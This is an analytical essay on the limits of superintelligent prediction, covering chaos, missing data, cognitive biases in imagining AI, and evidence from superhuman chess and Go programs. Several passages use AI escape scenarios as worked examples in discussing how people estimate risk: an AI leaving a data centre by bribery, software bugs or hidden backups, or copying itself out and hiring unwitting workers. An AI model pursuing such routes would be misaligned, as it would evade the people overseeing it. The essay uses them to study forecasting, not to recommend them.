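The practical gain from the new 3SUM method is tiny. Ignoring other overhead, it would halve the work only once a list had about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers, and the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But able people had looked for a better method for decades without finding one, and the claim that none existed was still wrong. A superintelligence can't get round a theorem whose assumptions hold, but it may well find a method people have missed.

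### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A machine with unlimited computing power would still struggle to forecast the weather a few months ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is *δ*, the error after a time *t* is about *δe*<sup>*λt*</sup>, where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. Setting *δe*<sup>*λT*</sup> equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the furthest ahead anyone can forecast:

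*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*)

When errors grow exponentially, large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only slightly, because its range grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors double every two days, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 doublings, or 40 days. Extending it by a full year would take a measurement about 10<sup>55</sup> times more precise.

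*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson for AI Impacts, notes that weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate. It suggests that this has taken exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, weather simulations are still less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate.

According to the formula, good enough measurements would allow forecasts as far ahead as anyone liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this might not be true of the atmosphere. Errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and they spread from small features to large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from storms to the weather of a whole continent, and each step at smaller sizes takes half as long as the next larger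 one. Measuring ever smaller features then extends the forecast by 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on, so the total never exceeds ten days. In Lorenz's own model, the limit was about an hour for clouds, a few days for storms and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns. His result depends on how much energy the smaller motions carry, so it shows that a fixed limit is possible but doesn't prove that the real atmosphere has one.

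Pinball becomes unpredictable much sooner. At the fivefold growth per bounce that AI Impacts found, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to the width of the ball in about twelve bounces. At scales smaller than an atom, the ball has no definite edge to measure.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

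Readers of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that an agent able to steer a system doesn't need to forecast how that system would behave if left alone. Suppose an agent wants to keep some quantity within one unit of a target for a year, and errors double every two days. If it can act only at the start, it must be accurate to about one part in 10<sup>55</sup>. If it can correct the quantity every two days, it only has to get within half a unit each time, because the error then grows to at most one unit before the next correction. Chaos can also help, because a small push made early enough has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used this to send a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

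An agent can steer a system this way only while it can keep intervening. Once the agent loses contact, the system soon stops doing what the agent wanted. Other agents can also push back, and they can make themselves harder to steer by basing some choices on secret randomness. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. It probably wouldn't protect them much, because con artists manage to manipulate people without predicting their every thought. They watch how the victim reacts and adjust what they say.

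### Missing data

Sometimes nobody has collected the relevant facts. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that more intelligence alone doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 1,000 patients and later hears from 700 of them, of whom 420 have recovered. The other 300 may all have recovered, or none may have. The recovery rate for the whole group is therefore somewhere between 42% and 72%. In general, if every outcome lies between 0 and 1, the hospital observes a share *p* of them, and their average is *m*, the average for everyone lies between

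*mp* and *mp* + (1 − *p*)

The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the outcomes are missing. It would be just as wide if the hospital treated a million patients and didn't hear from 30% of them. A superintelligence with the same data couldn't narrow it without assuming something about the missing patients.

When more data is missing, the range of possible values can cover almost everything. In May 2024 polling cited by Dominitz and Manski, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

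Analysts usually get a single figure by assuming that the missing people are like the ones who replied. For the hospital, that gives 60%. A more cautious analyst might assume only that the missing patients' recovery rate is within ten points of 60%, and conclude that the overall rate is between 57% and 63%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

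Some data are missing because nobody could ever collect them. A patient can't both take a drug and go without it, so nobody can observe both results for the same person. Assigning the drug at random largely solves this problem for average effects, if everyone follows the instructions and stays in the trial. Climate scientists can't run such a trial because there is only one Earth.

Dominitz and Manski expect that AI systems of the present kind won't do better than people at finding credible assumptions. They base this partly on published machine-learning research, which usually fills gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They accept that a future AI might use an approach nobody can now imagine. Their forecast is much weaker than their mathematics, because researchers' habits don't limit what an AI could do and nothing prevents a machine from using Manski's own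 methods. An AI might also know why patients drop out, or find the missing results in pharmacy records.

A superintelligence could also collect the missing data. If it traced 150 of the 300 patients, the range would shrink to 15 percentage points. But experiments can take a long time, because nobody can observe whether patients survive for five years until five years have passed. Detecting rare events also requires many patients. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 patients has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one case. A superintelligence might predict the side effect from the drug's chemistry, but it would then rely on data from earlier experiments.

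### Thinking harder about the same data

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the need for data to argue against an intelligence explosion. The argument starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = effort / resistance

If a system's effort to improve itself grows in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty of improving it stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. But the system may find the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones for later. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to its intelligence, the system improves at a constant rate and there is no intelligence explosion. Even then, steady growth could eventually take the system far beyond people.

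To find out how much resistance there might be, Benthall looks at prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. He models it with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*H*) is the probability that a system gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, known as the prior, and *P*(*H*|*D*) is the probability afterwards. *P*(*D*|*H*) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*D*) is how likely they are overall. A system could improve its predictions in four ways:

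- **Accuracy.** It could calculate the answer more exactly, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start from better beliefs, but without evidence it has no way to tell which beliefs are better.
- **Data.** It could get better data, but it has to get them from outside itself.

The available data limit what any intelligence can conclude. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A superintelligence with only these figures would get the same answer as a student. If the test were repeated independently and came back positive again, the chance would rise to about 50%.

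Benthall admits that the argument isn't decisive. Most real problems involve far too many hypotheses to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so a system could improve a great deal before reaching the limit of perfect accuracy. It may also be able to get much faster on the same hardware, as Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program suggests. And a system that can buy chips or run experiments need not rely on self-modification alone. Benthall leaves open how hard that would be, because it depends on the system's surroundings.

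Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, use little energy and work with slow nerve cells. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting offers some support. In a tournament on world events, the best participants, or superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most of the questions were outside any field the superforecasters specialised in, and they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. Sotala adds that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while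 computer models can handle thousands of variables.

But Tetlock also found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. A better forecaster might be able to predict further ahead, or the world might be too chaotic for that. We can't tell which from the tournament, because it compared people only with other people.

Sotala also argues that an AI could learn a lot without running experiments. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents, guessing a grandmaster's next move and then checking it. An AI could similarly test its predictions about people against the huge record of online conversations, though physics would probably still require new experiments. Sotala thinks no AI could make a single plan that covered every possibility, but it could still beat people by changing its plans faster and better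 than they could.

How much these arguments conflict depends on how much people have recorded but not yet understood. AlphaFold's success partly supports both. It learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 known structures, which researchers had studied for years without finding a method nearly as good. But it depended on those structures, which laboratories had taken decades to measure.

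## Experiments on how people imagine unfamiliar minds and futures

People who try to picture a superintelligence are limited by their imagination as well as their knowledge. Psychologists have measured some of these limits since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about aliens, gods, cars that won't start and a fictional woman called Linda. In one experiment, people had to imagine a superhuman computer.

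### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to draw an animal that might live on a planet elsewhere in the galaxy. Most of them gave it eyes or other sense organs, legs or other limbs, and matching left and right sides. When Ward told students that the animal had feathers, they tended to add wings and a beak. He called this "structured imagination" because people built the new animal from categories they already had.

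Rubin and Kontis had already found the same pattern with objects in 1983, when they asked people to design new coins and got designs much like existing ones. They had told people not to be creative or silly, which might explain the result, but Ward's students were given no such instruction and still drew familiar bodies.

In a later experiment, people gave extraterrestrials more humanlike bodies when told that the creatures were intelligent, had complex emotions or had opposable thumbs. The effect was smaller for traits that people consider less central to being human. The word "superintelligence" therefore refers to one of the traits most likely to make people think of a human.

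Hybrids such as mermaids and centaurs don't come from a single familiar animal, but *How to Build a Hybrid* (Shen and Gil, 2023) argues that people still build them according to five abstract patterns, which involve such things as the creature's parts, symmetry and orientation in space. Many pictures of a superintelligence are also hybrids, such as a human adviser with a computer's memory. Such a picture fits Vinge's weak superhumanity better than the strong kind.

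The drawings in Ward's experiment show where people get their ideas, but not that the ideas are wrong. An animal that moves around on any planet probably needs to sense what is in front of it, and matching sides make it easier to travel in a straight line. A student who reasoned this out would draw the same creature as one who copied a dog. Similarly, someone may expect a superintelligence to protect itself because people do, or because they have followed Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and only the second reason applies to machines.

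### God and Uncomp

A superintelligence may not have a body, so it matters more how people imagine an unfamiliar mind. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) studied this by asking university students about God. The students belonged to many religions, and many were atheists or agnostics, so Barrett and Keil told them to answer as if God exists. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 17 agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once, and none thought that God is in just one place at a time.

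The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy gets his leg stuck between rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but soon pushes a rock aside and frees the boy. Students then had about two seconds to decide whether each of several statements was in the story. One was that God helped the boy just after finishing with the other prayer. The story doesn't include this, and a God who can do many things at once wouldn't need to finish first. Students wrongly remembered statements of this kind 61% of the time, but answered 86% of the questions about plain facts correctly.

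Another 15 students heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093. Pairs of microscopic disks cover every square centimetre of the Earth, and through them Uncomp can read minds, move any object and do many things in many places at once. It has no central processor, and the disks never move. Fourteen of the students answered every question correctly in a quiz on this description, and the other made one mistake. But about half the time, they still wrongly remembered the stories as including humanlike details, and some remembered Uncomp moving.

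The result for Uncomp is weaker evidence than the result for God. The correct answer to every question about humanlike details was "no", so someone who guessed would also have been wrong half the time. Barrett and Keil thought the idea of Uncomp might have been too new and complicated for students to apply while following a story. The students who heard about God did worse than guessing, which suggests they were imagining someone with human limits.

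The questions might have led people to imagine God with human limits. To check this, Barrett and Keil asked 13 other students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 versions added human limits that weren't in the original. In a story about God listening to two birds near an airport, for example, one student wrote that a jet was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds. Only two added anything to make clear that God has no such limits.

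Barrett found a similar pattern among Hindus in northern India in 1998. In a review of later work, Heiphetz (2015) concluded that adults clearly separate God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less so in their automatic responses. Heiphetz suggests three possible reasons. People may start from a human mind and adjust too little, they may keep ideas they learned as children, or the habit may be a by-product of how human minds evolved. The first and third would apply equally to a superintelligence, but the second would apply only if people had picked up a humanlike picture of AI, perhaps from films.

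If people treat superintelligence in the same way, someone who says it can attend to a million things at once might still assume, for instance, that it won't notice an engineer walking towards the power switch while it is negotiating with a government.

### What a list leaves out

People can also make mistakes when they use a list instead of a story. In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a list leaves out (*Fault Trees*, reprinted in a 2012 book). They gave students a diagram of causes for a car not starting, and asked how many of every 100 failures each cause would account for. The full diagram had six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh category called "all other problems". The 93 students who saw it put 7.8% of failures in that category.

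Other students saw a diagram with only three of the named causes, and the researchers warned them that these probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report the results in *Facts vs. Fears*, along with those for professional mechanics who did the same task.

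| Who saw the shorter diagram | Missing causes | "All other problems" should get | It got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In a second study, people who saw a shorter diagram also thought that a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

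The same thing could easily happen with a list of what an AI might do. Suppose engineers list four ways for an AI to get out of a data centre: stealing a password, bribing a guard, using a software bug, and hiding a copy of itself in a backup. A manager who reads the list may give all other methods a combined probability of only a few per cent. Even a manager who allowed for every known method would leave out those nobody has thought of.

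The manager can't use the experiment to work out how much to leave for those. Its "correct" answers came from people who had seen the full diagram, not from records of real breakdowns, so those answers may also have been too low. With ordinary security failures, the manager could check how many past break-ins used methods that weren't on the list at the time. If 30 out of 100 did, 30% would be a sensible starting point, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

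People who list reasons why an AI's plan would fail also leave things out. The AI might have a method its opponents haven't thought of, but its plan might also run into an obstacle the storyteller hasn't thought of. The fault-tree result is therefore a reason to distrust both kinds of list.

Psychologists disagree about why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that don't come easily to mind. Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people instead start by giving every item on a list the same probability and then adjust too little. They would start at about 14% each for seven categories and 25% each for four.

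If Fox and Clemen are right, a list can also make a danger seem too likely. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a cause into two made it seem more important. Similarly, "the AI tricks an employee" may seem more likely if the engineers replace it with three entries for tricking a guard, a programmer and a cleaner. The manager could check for this by asking two groups to estimate the same danger from lists that are divided differently. If the totals differ a lot, they depend partly on how the list is divided.

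### Why detailed stories seem likely

In the best-known experiment on how detail affects judgments of likelihood, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% of undergraduates thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a group of 60 asked which of the two they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the more detailed option.

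Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasts. In October 1980, they asked 93 people to imagine that the tennis champion Björn Borg had reached the next Wimbledon final. Borg had just won the tournament for the fifth time, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. People could easily make a similar mistake about a superintelligence. "Its first attempt to escape fails, but it gets out in the end" may sound more likely than "its first attempt to escape fails", because people expect such a capable agent to win.

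People might have misunderstood the word "probability", so Tversky and Kahneman also used dice. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of those playing for real money chose it, presumably because they expected a mostly green die to produce more greens.

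Gigerenzer (1991) criticised this research, arguing that many of the supposed errors are not errors and depend on how researchers word the question. When they ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people get it wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people also make large, systematic mistakes about frequencies. Both sides could accept a practical check for someone who finds a story about AI convincing, which is to imagine 100 futures that start the same way and ask in how many of them every part of the story comes true.

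Suppose the story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked:

| Step | Chance that the story has held up so far |
|---|---|
| The AI finds a bug in its data centre's software | 80% |
| It copies itself to a rented computer | 64% |
| It earns money online | 51% |
| It hires people who think they work for an ordinary company | 41% |
| They build it a laboratory | 33% |

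Each step in a five-step story seems likely at 80%, but the whole story has only a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Adding a sixth step at 80% would reduce it to 26%, even if it made the story easier to picture.

This is the chance that the AI gets a laboratory through one particular series of steps, not the chance that it gets one at all. Suppose that whenever a step fails, the AI has another way to reach the same point that works half the time. Each step then has a 90% chance, and the AI gets its laboratory 59% of the time. A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A hundred steps at 99% each give a total of only 37%, so the result depends heavily on whether 99% was too low for steps that were almost certain.

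### Underestimating growth

Stories about self-improving AI often involve exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same factor at every step. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people such series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue them by intuition. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them first didn't help.

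*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the error with a simple model. If a series grows as *e*<sup>*bx*</sup>, people continue it roughly as if it grew as *e*<sup>*βbx*</sup>, where *β* is usually below 0.2. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 multiplies by about 2.7 at each step and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would guess about 400.

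The same person would guess that a system that doubled its speed every month would be about five times as fast after a year, when it would actually be 4,096 times as fast.

Later experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth under many conditions, though not all. Schonger and Sele (2021) list studies of plant growth, pollution, economic growth and personal finance. In another experiment, 521 people continued trends on graphs. They were accurate about straight lines but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as most real data are. The error was smaller among people who knew more mathematics and on graphs with a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks like a straight line.

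Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people also made much smaller errors when the numbers were inverted so that the series fell instead of rising. For example, a forecaster could ask how much one calculation will cost in ten years instead of how many calculations a dollar will buy.

These methods only help people continue a curve correctly, but the real process may not follow it. For example, the efficiency of conventional chips can double fewer than eight times from its 2023 level before reaching the limit Ho and colleagues estimated. A low guess may therefore turn out to be right, whether the person expected growth to slow or underestimated the curve.

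### Experts with time and paper

Most people in these experiments were students who answered quickly and had little reason to care about the result. Researchers who write about superintelligence have months to think and can do calculations, so they will probably avoid some of these errors.

Knowing the subject does not reliably prevent the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians medical cases, including one about a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. When the physicians could compare the options directly, 91% on average rated a combination such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake about Linda. People also tend to accept the correction when someone points out the mistake. Physicians in another group were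 surprised and dismayed by their mistakes, and 76% of 88 students recognised the correct argument about the dice when they saw it written next to the wrong one.

An expert who writes down the five steps and multiplies their probabilities won't get 80%, and one who uses the formula for exponential growth won't get 400. But both experts have to realise that a calculation is needed and choose reasonable numbers for it.

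The tendency to imagine other minds as humanlike is harder to remove. Barrett and Keil repeated their story experiment with about 80 students who had the printed text in front of them and unlimited time. Some read about God, some about Superman, and others about three invented beings with powers like God's. The scores below are adjusted for students' mistakes about plain facts, so 100% would mean no extra errors about the character's abilities.

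| Character and instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, "radically different from a human" | 56% |
| God, with no special instructions | 62% |
| God, after rating a list of God's abilities | 77% |
| Invented beings, with a description of their abilities to refer to | 93% |

The small differences among the first three could easily be chance. Giving students time and paper was therefore not enough, and neither was telling them to think of something very unlike a person. They did well when they had a written description of what the character could do. Someone reasoning about a superintelligence could likewise write down the abilities they assume it has and check each step of a story against them. This catches contradictions, such as a system that monitors every camera failing to see the engineer, but it can't show whether the assumed abilities are realistic.

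Working on paper helps least when the list is incomplete, because calculation can't reveal a cause that nobody wrote down. Experience seems to help. The mechanics in the table moved about 41% of the missing causes' share into "all other problems", whereas students who saw the same diagram moved 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

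Experts can also be too sure of their numbers. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. They were predicting the same embankment, so one unusual patch of clay could have misled them all. Similarly, people who forecast superintelligence read the same books and may all leave out the same possibility. They also have no experience with a superintelligence, whereas the mechanics had an average of about 15 years' experience with cars.

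## Evidence from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since 1997, and Go programs since 2016. Experts have had years to study these programs' games, so researchers can check how far people can predict a stronger player, follow its ideas and learn from it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Go players call this a shoulder hit and usually play it closer to the edge. Traditional teaching held that one on the fifth line gives away too much territory along the side. One commentator on the English broadcast thought the move was a mistake, and the other, the professional Michael Redmond, called it very strange. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.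 AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human experts' moves. This network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search through possible continuations favoured it. Someone using an excellent model of human play to predict AlphaGo would therefore have gone wrong exactly where AlphaGo was better than humans. But humans can also make moves this unlikely. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also put at about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

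People also misjudged the result of the match. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, judging by games AlphaGo played in October 2015, but it had improved a great deal in the five months before the match.

Professionals have since played fifth-line shoulder hits themselves, and they can explain that the move concedes territory at the side in return for influence over the centre. This explains why move 37 was worth considering, but not why it was better than playing on any of the other 324 empty points.

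Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, treats move 37 as evidence of a physical limit on human understanding. Li starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat released when a bit is erased. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can process only a limited amount of information at a time. Li argues that people understand a move by breaking it into steps that each fit within this limit, and that a system with a much larger energy budget may find strategies that cannot be broken down this way. People could then check that such a strategy wins, but they could never know why, and would have to memorise its moves.

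People can't absorb a thousand-page book of Go commentary in a second, but thermodynamics isn't the reason. The book contains about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits, and the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second at body temperature, at Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Superhuman game programs don't need vastly more power than a brain either. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which a chess program played up to 12 strong players at once on one home graphics card. Nvidia rates that card at 575 watts, or about 48 watts a game with all 12 running.

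Li's conclusion also holds only for strategies that can't be explained in steps small enough for a human to follow. A move that professionals have since adopted is poor evidence that such strategies exist.

### Learning or copying

Li expects people to memorise a superhuman player's moves without understanding them. Go offers a way to test this, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs since about 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after either choice. If the human move left a 52% chance and KataGo's would have left 55%, the human move scored 97 out of 100.

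The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. The study looked at the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so a player's gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points if the opponent played no better than before.

Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence not found in any previous game. On average, these novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

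Players appear to have learned more than the program's specific moves. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. Players also got better at answering opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Play improved even after move 21, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records.

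The last result doesn't rule out memorisation, because Go players learn many standard sequences for a single corner of the board and can use them even when the rest of the board is new. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, although such a sudden improvement after 66 years of little change makes other causes less likely. Memorising probably explains some of the improvement but not all. Playing better moves also doesn't prove that players could explain them. Lee said after the match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. That doubt is a reason to experiment more, even for a player who doesn't understand why the old moves were wrong.

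### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They worked like this:

1. They collected chess positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Any idea that separated the two versions had probably developed late in training, so it was unlikely to be basic.
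2. AlphaZero's network represents each position as thousands of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a weighted sum of these numbers, using as few of them as possible, that stayed higher along the preferred line. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.
3. They found other positions where the same concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. They used some of these to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
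4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those left.
5. They turned positions that illustrated the surviving concepts into puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts behind them, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

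| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and brought it back to the natural square after Black had pushed a pawn to drive it away. This detour, which seems to waste time, matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen (worth nine points) for a knight and a bishop (worth six together). Because the pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White stands better; if it were still on its original square, White would be losing. A reader who plays a little chess can follow this explanation, though a world champion didn't think of the plan unaided.

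The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it tested only four players. The study also had no control group that tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may just have learned to look for strange-looking moves, although top grandmasters already do that.

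The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the third step kept only the concepts that a weaker program had managed to learn. Many of the rejected concepts were probably meaningless, or useful in just one position, but some may have been real ideas that were too hard to teach this way. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

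### Familiar ideas, better used

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence's inventions may look more familiar than people expect. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. It wins by controlling the centre, protecting its king and restricting the opponent's pieces, as human experts do, but more consistently. Experts can usually name the advantages and drawbacks of its moves, even when they can't say why it preferred one good move to another. The paper predicts that a very capable machine asked to design a fusion power plant would similarly start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and plan experiments, but more efficiently than people do.

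Research on AlphaZero's network partly supports this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the numbers in the network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues found that, in one layer of the network, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways and human games in 7,857, a difference of only about 5%. But these counts don't measure how important each pattern is, and a few unfamiliar patterns could decide many games.

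Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only between 50% and 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. This might mean that the network chooses its moves using ideas people don't have, or that the deeper layers have dropped information that is no longer needed once the network is close to choosing a move.

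Readers of the essay pointed out that Go fits the familiarity argument less well. Superhuman programs changed how professionals open the game. For example, players had long thought it premature to invade a corner in the first few moves, but they began doing it regularly after AlphaGo. One reader suggested comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, since the machines' play seems less familiar in the games with more possible strategies. If that pattern continued, a superintelligence acting in the world, where there are more possible strategies than in Go, would seem even less familiar.

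Three games are too few to establish a trend. People had also studied chess and Go for centuries before the programs arrived, so the programs had many human ideas to rediscover. A machine working in a young science would have fewer. The essay's prediction is more plausible in an old and well-understood field such as electrical power.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

The same essay predicted that a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. The prediction assumed that AlphaZero was rated about 3500 and that a pawn was worth about 200 rating points, so starting without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1500. Since then, developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have built versions that specialise in giving odds, which means starting with pieces missing.

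Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match between the program and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three later matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The table also includes the program's blitz record against other top grandmasters and its results in Jerusalem. The seconds in the time column are added to a player's clock with each move.

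| Leela's missing piece | Human's thinking time | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
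| Queen | Bullet, usually about 1 minute | Nakamura | Drew the match |

In blitz, a person needs a rating of about 2400, nearly the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), to break even against Leela without its queen. The essay's figure of 1500 was therefore far too low for fast games. Leela has also played blitz games in which it started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 of these games against masters and grandmasters at its slower time limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14.

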